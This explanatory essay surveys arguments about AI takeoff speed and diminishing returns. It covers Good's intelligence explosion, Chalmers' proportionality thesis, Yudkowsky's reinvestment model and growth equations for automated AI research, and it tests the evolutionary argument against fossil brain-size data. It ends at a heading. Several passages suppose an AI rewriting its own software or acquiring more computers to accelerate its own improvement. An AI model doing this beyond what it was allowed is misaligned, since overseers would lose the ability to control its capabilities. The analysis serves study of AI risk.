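# AI takeoff and diminishing returns: what human evolution and past technological growth show

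## What do "takeoff" and "diminishing returns" mean?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how long that period would last and how progress would unfold within it. Much of the disagreement is about diminishing returns, that is, whether each further unit of effort put into better AI yields a smaller gain than the one before, and how much smaller. Some forecasters expect progress to continue past the human level without slowing, and they cite the evolution of human intelligence as evidence. Others point to older technologies, where researchers have had to work harder and harder to maintain the same rate of improvement. The two sides often misunderstand each other because "progress will not slow down" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may not support another.

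### Speed and continuity

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the course of AI development, describes takeoff as AI's passage from "a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, sorted takeoffs by duration. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These labels are hard to apply because nobody has fixed which events mark the start and end of a takeoff.

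Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a definition that can be checked against economic statistics. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% now, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far outside the economic record. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually for years but have little effect on the economy until just before it became transformative. Christiano's test would then miss the gradual progress, because output would jump even though the technology had not.

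Continuity is separate from speed. In a continuous takeoff, each new system improves on the last by about as much as people would expect from the recent trend, even if the trend itself is getting steeper. In a discontinuous takeoff, some system jumps far above the trend in one step. A takeoff could be continuous and last eight months, or it could start with one large jump and then continue for twenty years.

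### Machines that design better machines

The idea that AI might surpass its makers is nearly as old as the computer. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would before long "outstrip our feeble powers". The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, described how this might happen. In a 1962 essay, he guessed that a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more than one with that of a small lizard, but that a "further small percentage increase in cost" would then be enough for a baby Newton. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good wrote this before anyone had built even the lizard-level machine, but it is an early statement of the view that AI progress faces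 no special obstacle at the human level.

Good's best-known version came in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, usually dated to 1965 but sometimes to 1966. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". The term "intelligence explosion" now means a takeoff in which AI systems improve AI, which accelerates progress.

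Good's reasoning gives a sequence of machines, each better than the last, but it does not establish how much better. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can build a successor 10% more intelligent again, and intelligence passes a hundred times its starting value after 49 generations. If instead a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, every machine is still better than the one that built it, as Good required, but intelligence never gets more than about 21% above its starting point.

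Chalmers distinguished this possibility from two other obstacles. Intelligence might have an upper limit close to the human level, or humans might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves even if such systems are possible. He thought both unlikely and called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of these structural obstacles. He still found the proportionality thesis plausible, because small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. For example, Turing helped to bring about the computer, while an average person designs nothing of comparable importance. This example supports the thesis less than it seems to, because it does not separate Turing's ability from his timing. He worked when the field was new and its easiest discoveries had not yet been made. The example also compares people at one moment, whereas the thesis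 is about what happens after many generations, each of which has used up some of the available improvements.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute restated the problem in terms of investment. The open question, for him, is how large the returns are on cognitive reinvestment, the use of gains in intelligence to produce further gains. He illustrated the possible answers with a nuclear pile, whose behavior depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces by causing fissions. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the first critical pile, at Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes.

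In Yudkowsky's pile metaphor, a k below 1 gives an "intelligence fizzle". Computer scientists know of many problems where a steady gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so an AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself might get back only log(w). If w is 1,000, the return is 6.908, using natural logarithms. If the AI adds that return to its work and invests again, it gets 6.915, and another round gives the same figure to three decimal places. On this view, even millions of artificial geniuses would achieve little more than one would.

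If k is slightly above 1, the result is "intelligence combustion". The world economy has long consisted of clever agents who reinvest what they discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially without collapsing or exploding. Machines that join this economy would raise its growth rate gradually, and no single AI would contribute more than a small fraction of the total. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this position to the economist Robin Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

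An "intelligence explosion" corresponds to k well above 1, with returns that arrive promptly because the AI can rewrite its own software or get more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Yudkowsky's case for it rests partly on human evolution and partly on a difference between people and machines. People have reinvested their discoveries in many things, but never in larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could make the equivalent improvements to itself. This real difference is a reason to expect a new feedback loop, but we can't tell from it alone how strong the loop would be.

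### No speed bump, no diminishing returns, self-acceleration

Bostrom's formula for takeoff helps distinguish the different things people mean when they say that progress will not slow. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of his chapter on takeoff, gives the rate of change in intelligence as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort going into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard it is for that effort to do so.

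A speed bump is a level of ability at which recalcitrance jumps, so further gains suddenly take much more effort. Someone who denies that there is a speed bump near the human level is denying only that jump. Recalcitrance may still have been rising steadily, and may keep rising. The claim that returns do not diminish is much stronger, because it rules out the steady rise too. Self-accelerating progress depends on the ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance. If AI systems add optimization power faster than recalcitrance rises, progress speeds up even though each step is harder than the last.

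Returns can diminish sharply without a speed bump, as a logarithmic curve shows. Suppose ability equals the base-2 logarithm of all the effort so far. One unit of effort gives an ability of 0, two units give 1, four give 2, and 1,024 give 10. The first point of ability takes one further unit of effort, and the tenth takes 512. Each point takes twice as much effort as the one before it, whether below, at or above the human level, so the curve has no speed bump. With a speed bump, the seventh point, say, might take a thousand times as much effort as the sixth, with the ordinary doubling resuming afterwards. A historical record in which nothing special happens at the human level is therefore compatible with very poor returns beyond it.

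Whether returns diminish also depends on the scale of measurement. Chalmers conceded that if the argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one. The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example from chess in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). A player's Elo rating is, apart from some constants, the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, which means that their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown roughly exponentially. A claim that returns diminish is therefore incomplete without the units of both gain and effort. Speed bumps depend less on the choice of scale, because stretching an axis smoothly can straighten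 a gentle bend but cannot remove a sharp kink.

### The growth equation

Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for how effort turns into progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI software:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is software quality, which covers the algorithms, data and code behind an AI system, and dA/dt is the rate at which A rises. E is research effort, the amount of research labour, human or artificial. The equation leaves out shortages of computer chips and data. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, E^λ / A^β, which has the same form as Bostrom's fraction, with effort on top and difficulty underneath.

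The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. This is called the fishing-out effect, because the easiest fish are caught first. Any β above zero means ideas are getting harder to find. If research effort stays fixed, each doubling of A halves the growth rate when β is 1 and cuts it to a quarter when β is 2. The exponent λ measures how progress responds to more researchers working at once, which is called the stepping-on-toes effect. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, progress is only 41% faster, because the researchers partly duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

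If AI does all the research, E might grow in proportion to A, and Chan and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. If better software halves the computing power each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. If better software instead makes each system more capable, the effective number of researchers might also rise in proportion, though they call this assumption potentially questionable. Ord adds that a model in which A stands for efficiency describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, since there are more researchers but they are no cleverer.

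With units chosen so that E equals A, the growth rate becomes A^λ / A^β, or A^(λ−β). Chan and colleagues call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research effort. Under full automation, growth speeds up as A rises if r is above 1, because the exponent λ−β is then positive. The growth rate stays constant if r equals 1 and falls if r is below 1.

For example, suppose that λ = 1 and the first doubling of A takes one year, whatever the value of β. For the next doubling to take the same time, research effort has to rise by a factor of 2^β. Under full automation, it rises by a factor of 2, because E doubles along with A.

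| β | r | Extra effort needed to keep the pace, per doubling | Five doublings if AI does all the research | Five doublings with a fixed workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 times | 31 years | 341 years |
| 1 | 1 | 2 times | 5 years | 31 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.41 times | about 2.8 years | about 11 years |

With β at 2, each doubling requires four times the effort of the last, but AI supplies only twice as much, so each doubling takes twice as long: 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 years. With β at 1, the effort required and the effort supplied both double, so every doubling takes a year. With β at 0.5, the effort supplied grows faster than the effort required, and each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. Ideas get harder to find in all three rows, and the last column shows that progress would slow in each of them if the workforce never grew. In the bottom row progress accelerates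 anyway, because the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the work.

"Harder to find" refers here to percentage gains. In the bottom row, a fixed workforce would add more to A each year, but the yearly addition would be a shrinking fraction of the existing A. Returns would therefore be rising if measured in absolute units. Doublings are the natural unit for this model because doubling A doubles the research workforce.

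The threshold at r = 1 also differs from Yudkowsky's threshold at k = 1. A pile with a constant k slightly above 1 grows exponentially, with a steady doubling time, which corresponds to r = 1. His fizzle comes to a halt, but when r is below 1, as in the top row, A keeps rising for ever and each doubling takes longer than the last. If r stayed above 1, A would reach infinity at a finite date. No real process can do that, and Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits.

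From here on, r always means λ/β, but papers on this subject use different notation. Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β, the power of A in the equation once AI does all the research. His r and λ/β both cross 1 when λ equals β, but elsewhere they can differ. In the bottom row of the table λ/β is 2 and Ord's r is 1.5; in the top row they are 0.5 and 0. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), write φ for 1 − β. When research labour can readily stand in for computing power, their condition for an explosion is that φ + λ exceeds 1, which is the same as λ exceeding β.

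## How does the argument from human evolution run?

In the growth equation, whether AI progress speeds up or fades depends on how quickly the work gets harder, and nobody has measured that for minds well beyond the human level. Human evolution is the only known process that turned roughly an ape's brain into a human one. Natural selection supplied the effort, and fossils give approximate dates for the results. If each gain in intelligence had taken far more selection than the one before, the later gains should have come much more slowly. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argued that the later gains did not slow down in this way, which he took as a reason to expect no slowdown when AI passes the human level.

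### Earlier readings of the same history

*Re: Human AI to superhuman*, a 1998 post on the Extropians mailing list, an early online forum about future technology, described human evolution as "a series of breakthroughs and bottlenecks" rather than a smooth process. In that account, long periods of stability ended in sudden leaps, such as the arrival of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe. If AI developed the same way, its progress would include stalls as well as bursts.

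Yudkowsky developed his version ten years later, in a late-2008 blog debate with Robin Hanson about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished the posts. In one of them, *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky wrote that constant selection on the genes of the hominid line (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) had improved brains at a rate that was "roughly, linear or accelerating". He also saw a faint sign of a threshold in the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Perhaps a brain becomes far more powerful once some last component is in place, and further gains suddenly become easier. He gave the idea little weight, because the two lineages separated long enough ago for much else to have changed.

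*Surprised by Brains*, another of his posts from the debate, is a dialogue between a believer and a sceptic who are watching the first hominids. The sceptic reasons that natural selection took millions of years to arrive at good designs, so brains are unlikely to produce very different results. The sceptic was wrong about the pace. The 2013 paper accordingly uses the evolutionary record only to judge whether later gains took more selection than earlier ones, not to predict how many years AI will need.

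### The argument as premises

The paper alternates between the evolutionary record and Yudkowsky's conclusions from it. The rough outline of the argument below separates the two.

1. Observation: natural selection worked in essentially the same way throughout the evolution of mammals, with no innovation on the scale of sexual reproduction along the way.
2. Observation: the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.
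3. Observation: human brains became about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, and one species ended up far ahead of all others in intelligence.
4. Inference: successive gains in intelligence did not take steeply increasing amounts of selection.
5. Inference: engineers, who can plan ahead, will find each step no harder than natural selection did, and steps that were relatively easy for selection will be relatively easy for them.
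6. Inference: the difficulty of improving a mind does not jump just above the human level.
7. Inference: an AI can apply its intelligence to improving itself, so the effort going into the work grows as the AI improves.
8. Conclusion: an AI that comes close to human intelligence will pass it without stalling, and its progress will then accelerate.

The claim about successive gains is that returns do not diminish steeply, and the claim about the human level is that there is no speed bump there. Evolution cannot provide direct evidence for the second claim, because the record stops at humans. Yudkowsky defends it by saying that there is no known reason for difficulty to start "curving sharply upward" at that point. He adds that human reasoning looks far from optimal. Most people, for instance, cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, although their brains contain enormous computing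 machinery. This is a fair reason to think that better minds are possible, but it does not show how much effort it would take to design them.

Most of the paper's evolutionary reasoning supports the fourth statement. It draws on fossil dates, the energy brains use, the absence of close rivals to humans, and the mathematics of how mutations spread.

### The time between fossils

*Australopithecus* was a genus of upright-walking apes with small brains. Yudkowsky assumes that about 3.2 million years passed between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. If the second interval had been ten times as long as the first, it would have lasted 32 million years.

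He acknowledges the obvious objection that anyone can pick three fossils, and that the intervals between them mean little unless the two steps brought similar gains in intelligence. On his figures, the rate of improvement fell if the second gain was less than about 56% as large as the first (1.8 divided by 3.2), and nobody has a scale of intelligence for comparing the two gains. In a reply he describes as waving his hands, he cites preserved tools and campfires, throat shapes suited to speech, and a graph of brain size over time. All of these look to him like a straight line or one that bends moderately upward. Measurements of fossil skulls can test the claim about brain size, but not the others.

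A second difficulty is that selection pressure on intelligence, meaning how strongly differences in intelligence affect the number of surviving offspring, probably grew over time. Competition between two humans is much more likely to depend on their brains than competition between two scorpions, so selection on intelligence would have become stronger as hominids did more with their brains. If intelligence improved at a steady pace while the pressure grew, each unit of pressure produced less improvement. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says it would be surprising if returns on selection were not lower than returns on time. He thinks returns on selection could still be strictly linear, because brain size seems to have grown faster than linearly over time.

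How much room there is depends on how much the selection pressure grew. He considers an extreme case in which selection on brains was a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus* than before. The last 1.8 million years would then contain as much selection on brains as 1.8 billion years at the earlier rate. The human brain looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain rather than the new organ that so much selection might be expected to produce, but he does not treat this as proof that selection was weak. A mutation that is useful only alongside another has no advantage until the other is common, so complicated machinery has to accumulate in sequence. A few hundred thousand generations leave time for only a limited number of these steps, however strong the pressure.

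### Why the brain did not shrink

The human brain makes up 2% of body weight but uses 20% of a resting person's calories, and 65% of a newborn's, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. Energy that goes to the brain is not available to the immune system or the muscles. Yudkowsky argues that in a species roughly in balance with its environment, one more unit of energy should produce the same gain in offspring wherever the body uses it. If that unit produced a larger gain in the immune system than in the brain, selection would favor individuals with smaller brains and stronger immune systems until the gains were equal again.

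Now suppose that a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking has little further value, selection will favor saving the energy, and the brain will shrink. Similarly, a person whose rooms are already as bright as they like will respond to more efficient light bulbs by using the same amount of light and paying less. But cheaper light can also lead people to light so many more rooms that their total spending on lighting rises, which economists call the Jevons paradox. Hominid brains followed this second pattern, growing and using more energy as their algorithms (their procedures for processing information) improved.

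The brain could also have shrunk because one part of it was hard to enlarge. Yudkowsky illustrates this with meals that each need a hot dog and a bun. Every bun takes one unit of work, but the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, the third three, and so on. Nine meals therefore take 54 units, 9 for the buns and 45 for the hot dogs. If buns stop taking any work, 54 units are not enough for a tenth meal, because ten hot dogs take 55. It then makes sense to stay at nine meals and save the work. Since hominid brains grew instead, he concludes that larger brains still brought more thinking, and that more thinking still brought more offspring.

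This rules out very steep diminishing returns, but not diminishing returns in general. Let x be the energy the brain uses, a the amount of thinking it gets from each unit of energy, and p the loss to the rest of the body for each unit diverted. If the benefit of thinking is logarithmic, selection favors the x that maximizes ln(ax) − px, which is x = 1/p. This doesn't depend on a, so better algorithms leave the brain the same size. If the benefit is a square root, the best value is x = a/(4p²), so the brain doubles in size when its efficiency doubles. A square root still has diminishing returns, since four times as much thinking brings only twice the benefit. In both cases the brain also grows if p falls, for example because food becomes easier to get, so growth alone doesn't show that algorithms improved.

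In *New report*, the post that announced the paper, Yudkowsky presented the growth of the brain as evidence about "marginal fitness returns", not about how intelligence scales with brain size. The paper likewise describes the result as qualitative and says it tells us "very little quantitatively" about what a larger brain would achieve with the same algorithms. Balasubramanian, a researcher quoted in Scientific American, considers a law of diminishing returns "very likely" if one simply keeps adding brain cells, and the energy argument is consistent with this. Yudkowsky also allows that the benefits of greater intelligence may have levelled off in very recent evolution, enough for more efficient brains to become smaller.

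### One species far ahead

Yudkowsky argues that if returns on selection were steeply diminishing, humans should have close competitors. If full grammar took much more selection to evolve than protolanguage, a simpler form of speech in which words hardly combine, then chimpanzees should have had time to reach protolanguage while hominids were slowly acquiring grammar. Millions of species are poisonous, but none has become so much more poisonous than the rest that it has taken over. Intelligence looks different, because one species dominates and no other is close to its level.

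On the logarithmic curve described earlier, a lineage with 1,024 units of selection has an ability of 10, and one with 512 units has an ability of 9. Twice as much selection adds only one point of ability. If ability were proportional to selection, the first lineage would be twice as able as the second.

However, the example assumes that both lineages were under broadly similar pressure to become intelligent. If hominids had 1,024 units of pressure and chimpanzees had one, the same logarithmic curve would put hominids at 10 and chimpanzees at 0. So even steeply diminishing returns could produce a wide gap if the pressures differed enough, and Yudkowsky himself thinks that selection on hominid brains intensified greatly. The absence of rivals supports his case only to the extent that the difference in pressure was modest.

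Hanson and Yudkowsky record that in the 2008 debate Hanson had suggested another explanation for one competitor's dominance, attributing it largely to how much information leaks between competitors. The form of life now on Earth seems to have eliminated every other form, whereas farming and industry spread from their inventors to their neighbors, and the outcome was far less unequal. The 2013 paper uses similar reasoning on a different question, whether one AI project could outrun all the others. China's economy was then growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because a country that is behind can easily import knowledge. Chimpanzees could not catch up this way, because hominid genes did not enter their gene pool. This isolation helps to explain why no other species caught up with hominids, whether or not returns were diminishing, but it doesn't explain how hominids got ahead.

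### Mutations too weak to spread

The remaining support is the most mathematical, and Yudkowsky uses it to limit how far returns could have fallen behind a screen of rising selection pressure. Suppose a new mutation has an advantage s, so that its carriers leave on average 1 + s times as many offspring as the rest of the population. Most such mutations disappear by chance while only a few individuals carry them. Population genetics gives two approximate formulas for a population of N individuals:

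probability of spreading to everyone ≈ 2s

generations needed to do so ≈ 2 ln(N) / s

For an advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000, the probability is 2 × 0.03, or 6%. The natural logarithm of 500,000 is about 13.12, so the spread takes 2 × 13.12 / 0.03, or about 875 generations. With a smaller advantage, the probability is lower and the spread takes longer.

| Advantage s | Probability of spreading | Average number of times the mutation must arise | Generations to spread |
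|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | about 17 | about 875 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | about 167 | about 8,750 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | about 1,667 | about 87,500 |

At 25 years per generation, the mutation in the top row spreads in about 22,000 years. The mutation in the bottom row takes about 2.2 million years, longer than the time from *Homo erectus* to the present.

Yudkowsky concludes that three things cannot all be true: the gap in intelligence between chimpanzees and humans is small, there was a lot of selection, and the benefit of each successive mutation fell steeply. If the benefit had fallen that far, the mutations would not have spread and there would have been little evolution. He applies this even to a claim from molecular genetics that human genes have changed a hundred times faster since agriculture began. Faster change might mean more selection, but each mutation that spread must still have been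 beneficial.

He allows one exception, for sexual selection. If hominids competed for whichever mate seemed even slightly more intelligent, a tiny gain in intelligence could have brought a large gain in offspring. Each mutation would then have remained highly beneficial even after the improvements in thinking became small. An AI working on a scientific problem gets no such disproportionate benefit from being slightly better, so he would discount the evolutionary evidence to the extent that this kind of selection took place.

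The formulas also allow for more diminishing returns than his conclusion suggests. In the middle row, the advantage has fallen to a tenth of its original value, and the mutation still spreads in about 220,000 years. The formulas describe only how a useful mutation spreads once it has arisen. Useful mutations may have become rarer as brains improved, even if each one spread as readily as before. The only sign of this would be a slower pace of change, so the argument again depends on the fossil dates and runs into the problem of measuring intelligence.

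### From natural selection to engineering

Even if the evolutionary record is as smooth as Yudkowsky believes, it is a record of mutation and selection, whereas AI is built by engineers. Yudkowsky connects the two by claiming that, at every point, intelligent engineering should be no harder than natural selection. Engineers can imagine a whole design, foresee a problem and change the plan before building anything, while selection can keep only changes that are immediately useful. Freely rotating wheels are highly efficient but rare in living things because a half-evolved wheel is usually useless. To convey how slow selection is, he asks readers to imagine that each 2% improvement to car engines since the Model T had a 4% chance of being adopted and took a thousand generations to adopt.

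Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to reach *Homo erectus*, but got from there to *Homo sapiens* comparatively quickly. Yudkowsky expects that if engineers can build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus*, they will need less additional effort to match *Homo sapiens* than they have already spent.

He tests this against an imagined history in which engineers take 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*. This history is strictly consistent with his claim about relative difficulty, because engineers might be vastly better than evolution at reaching the *erectus* level and only somewhat better at the final step. Both stages would then be easier for engineers than for evolution, even though the second took longer than the first.

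Yudkowsky accepts that this is possible but says he would be astonished if it happened. His main reason is that the final step would have to be relatively easy for natural selection for some reason that did not apply to engineers, and there is no evidence of such a reason. He also points out that humans and chimpanzees share most of their neural architecture, and compares human intelligence to a thin layer of icing on a chimpanzee cake. He argues that anyone able to build the cerebral cortex, the limbic system and the rest of *Homo erectus* would already have nearly everything needed for human intelligence, and should not need another 90 years to add what was missing.

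If he learned that the second stage had taken that long, he would conclude that the engineers had never built anything like *Homo erectus*. He would infer that they had matched its performance in some other way, as chess programs beat people without thinking as people do, and that their method had then failed to extend to what *Homo sapiens* can do. This substantially qualifies the argument, because the comparison then depends on AI reaching human abilities by something like the evolutionary route.

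A calculation shows how much the argument depends on this likeness. Suppose natural selection took roughly 500 million years to produce *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million more to produce *Homo sapiens*. If engineers find each step no harder than natural selection did, the second stage should take them at most 1.8 million years, a limit that easily allows for 90 years. If engineering effort instead kept the same proportions as evolutionary time, 80 years for the first stage would imply about three and a half months for the second. Assuming the same proportions would rule out far more timelines than the upper limit, which is easy to believe but excludes almost none, but that assumption is also much more open to dispute.

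### When the AI does the improving

The last step replaces the steady pressure of natural selection with the AI's own efforts, which increase as it becomes more intelligent. *Hard Takeoff* describes this as folding the curve in on itself. Under constant pressure, intelligence y rises linearly, y = mt. If the rate of improvement is proportional to current intelligence, dy/dt = my, and y grows exponentially. Yudkowsky expected real systems either to peter out or to grow explosively, because only an "exactly right law of diminishing returns" would keep an AI's progress slow enough for people to follow.

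One reader of the post objected that m can take any value, so the equation contains no boundary between slow and fast. At 2% a year, for instance, intelligence would double every 35 years. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a gradual takeoff while saying that nobody could calculate the course of a fast one. Yudkowsky answered that predicting the exact path of the asteroid Apophis is a different problem from estimating how small a region it must pass through to hit the Earth. The comparison is reasonable only if the range of values that give a gradual takeoff is small, and we can't measure m for an AI from human evolution.

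In the growth equation, linear returns to constant effort mean that β is 1. If λ is also 1 and an AI's research effort is proportional to its intelligence, r is exactly 1, which gives Yudkowsky's "intelligence combustion". An explosion needs better than linear returns. Yudkowsky's correction for rising selection pressure lowers the estimate towards linear, and judging by eye that a curve is "linear or moderately superlinear" doesn't establish whether the true value is above or below linear.

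## What do fossils and brains show about diminishing returns?

Yudkowsky's argument is about intelligence, which does not fossilize. Anthropologists can estimate brain size from fossil skulls, either by measuring how much water a cast of the brain cavity displaces or by scanning the skull. The two methods occasionally disagree. For one skull from Ngawi in Java, displacement gave 870 ml and a scan gave 959 ml, about 10% more. An error of that size is small compared with the growth in brains from about 450 to 1,500 ml, but it matters a great deal in disputes about when growth paused.

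### Brain volumes over three million years

Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, give average volumes for most known hominid species. For comparison, a chimpanzee's brain averages 405 ml.

| Species | Approximate date (years ago) | Mean volume | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3.0 million | 446 ml | 4 |
| *Homo ergaster* (early African *Homo erectus*) | 1.6 million | 825 ml | 4 |
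| *Homo erectus* in Java and China | 1.3 million to 110,000 | 959 ml | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000 to 200,000 | 1,227 ml | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 175,000 or earlier to 40,000 | 1,415 ml | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | about 30,000 | 1,499 ml | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens* today | present | 1,330 ml | over 500 |

Yudkowsky's two intervals, 3.2 and 1.8 million years, imply that *Australopithecus* appeared five million years ago, but its oldest known fossils are about 4.2 million years old. Using the middle of the range for *A. afarensis*, 3.45 million years ago, makes the two intervals closer to equal. His claim that the second did not take ten times as long as the first still holds by a wide margin. The stronger claim, that improvement was steady or accelerating, can be tested with average growth rates.

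| Interval | Length | Growth per million years | Percentage growth per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A. afarensis* to *H. ergaster* | 1.85 million years | 205 ml | 39% |
| *H. ergaster* to late Ice Age *H. sapiens* | 1.57 million years | 429 ml | 46% |
| *H. ergaster* to people today | 1.6 million years | 316 ml | 35% |

Brain volume grew about twice as fast in the second interval when measured in milliliters, but the percentage growth rate hardly changed, because volume increased by a factor of about 1.8 in each interval. If the series ends with people today, whose brains are smaller, percentage growth was slightly slower in the second interval. Gingerich (2022) argues in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* that proportional differences are the ones that matter when comparing similar brains. On that measure, these averages fit steady growth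 about as well as acceleration.

### Steady, stepped or accelerating?

Averages over more than a million years hide shorter-term changes. Gingerich combined 14 earlier studies into a series of 233 skulls and grouped the skulls into periods of 100,000 years, roughly the precision with which geologists can date such fossils. Brain size barely changed from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million, barely changed again until about 700,000, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago. All four phases differ significantly from random change. But with periods of 50,000 years, the two growth phases can't be distinguished from random change. A single line fitted through all the skulls shows a steady rise of about 52% per million years. Researchers therefore disagree about whether growth was smooth partly because they average over different lengths of time.

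Tattersall and colleagues also consider the growth episodic and connect most increases with the arrival of new species. East African fossils that many researchers assign to *Homo ergaster* show no consistent increase in brain size for about 800,000 years, until *Homo heidelbergensis* appeared with a much larger brain. Brains also grew separately in at least three lineages: *Homo erectus* in eastern Asia, the Neanderthals in Europe, and the ancestors of *Homo sapiens* in Africa.

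Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*. They analyzed 285 skulls, accounting for body weight and how closely the species were related. Because the date, species or body weight of many skulls is uncertain, they ran the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data, each with different plausible values. They found that brains grew relative to body weight within species, and faster in later species. The arrival of new species did not explain the growth. The correction for body weight is a weak point, because 184 of the skulls had no matching weight and the researchers drew one from the range known for similar fossils.

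Other statistical work favors acceleration. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) compared four models of relative brain size, using a score that rewards fit and penalizes complexity. The best model combined a trend towards larger brains with acceleration. It was clearly better than a steady trend, by about 6 points, but only 1.5 points better than acceleration without a trend. A flat start accounts for part of this pattern. In the 193 fossils of *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, cranial volumes stayed below or slightly above 500 ml until roughly two million years ago.

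These researchers disagree about the path brain growth took, but none finds that growth slowed as brains approached their modern size. This supports Yudkowsky, though the history of *Homo sapiens* itself supports him less.

### Did the brain then shrink?

Püschel and colleagues count *Homo sapiens* among the species whose brains grew fastest, but Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, found no trend in brain size over the species' 300,000 years. They were responding to a 2021 paper in which the anthropologist Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues concluded from 987 skulls that human brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago, as people in complex societies came to rely on each other's knowledge. Villmoare and Grabowski objected that 578 of the skulls came from the last 100 years and only 23 from the critical period between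 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. The decline disappeared when they averaged the skulls within each century, which gave every century equal weight regardless of how many skulls it had.

DeSilva and colleagues replied in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) that this method gives one unusual skull as much weight as hundreds of ordinary ones. Using a revised collection, they compared people today with 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls from before the end of the last Ice Age, which averaged 1,458 ml. They estimated that brains have shrunk by 100 to 150 ml, or about one standard deviation, the same range found by an earlier survey of some 14,000 skulls. But they agree with their critics that *Homo sapiens* brains did not grow during the Ice Age, which is hard to reconcile with Püschel and colleagues' result.

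The case for a decline in brain size is stronger than the case against it. Researchers working with different collections have found a decline in many parts of the world, and the case does not depend on the disputed date of 3,000 years ago. Bodies also became smaller over the same period, but according to *Shrunken Social Brains?*, brains shrank more than the change in body size would explain.

If growing brains are evidence that more thinking kept bringing benefits, as Yudkowsky's energy argument holds, then by the same test a long period without growth followed by a decline suggests that a larger brain had stopped being worth the energy it used. People did not necessarily become less intelligent. Tattersall and colleagues suggest that thinking in symbols, which they connect with the invention of language, achieved better results with less brain tissue. Once people thought this way, a large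 brain used energy unnecessarily. This would be like Yudkowsky's room that is already bright enough, where better light bulbs lead to a smaller electricity bill.

### From brain tissue to ability

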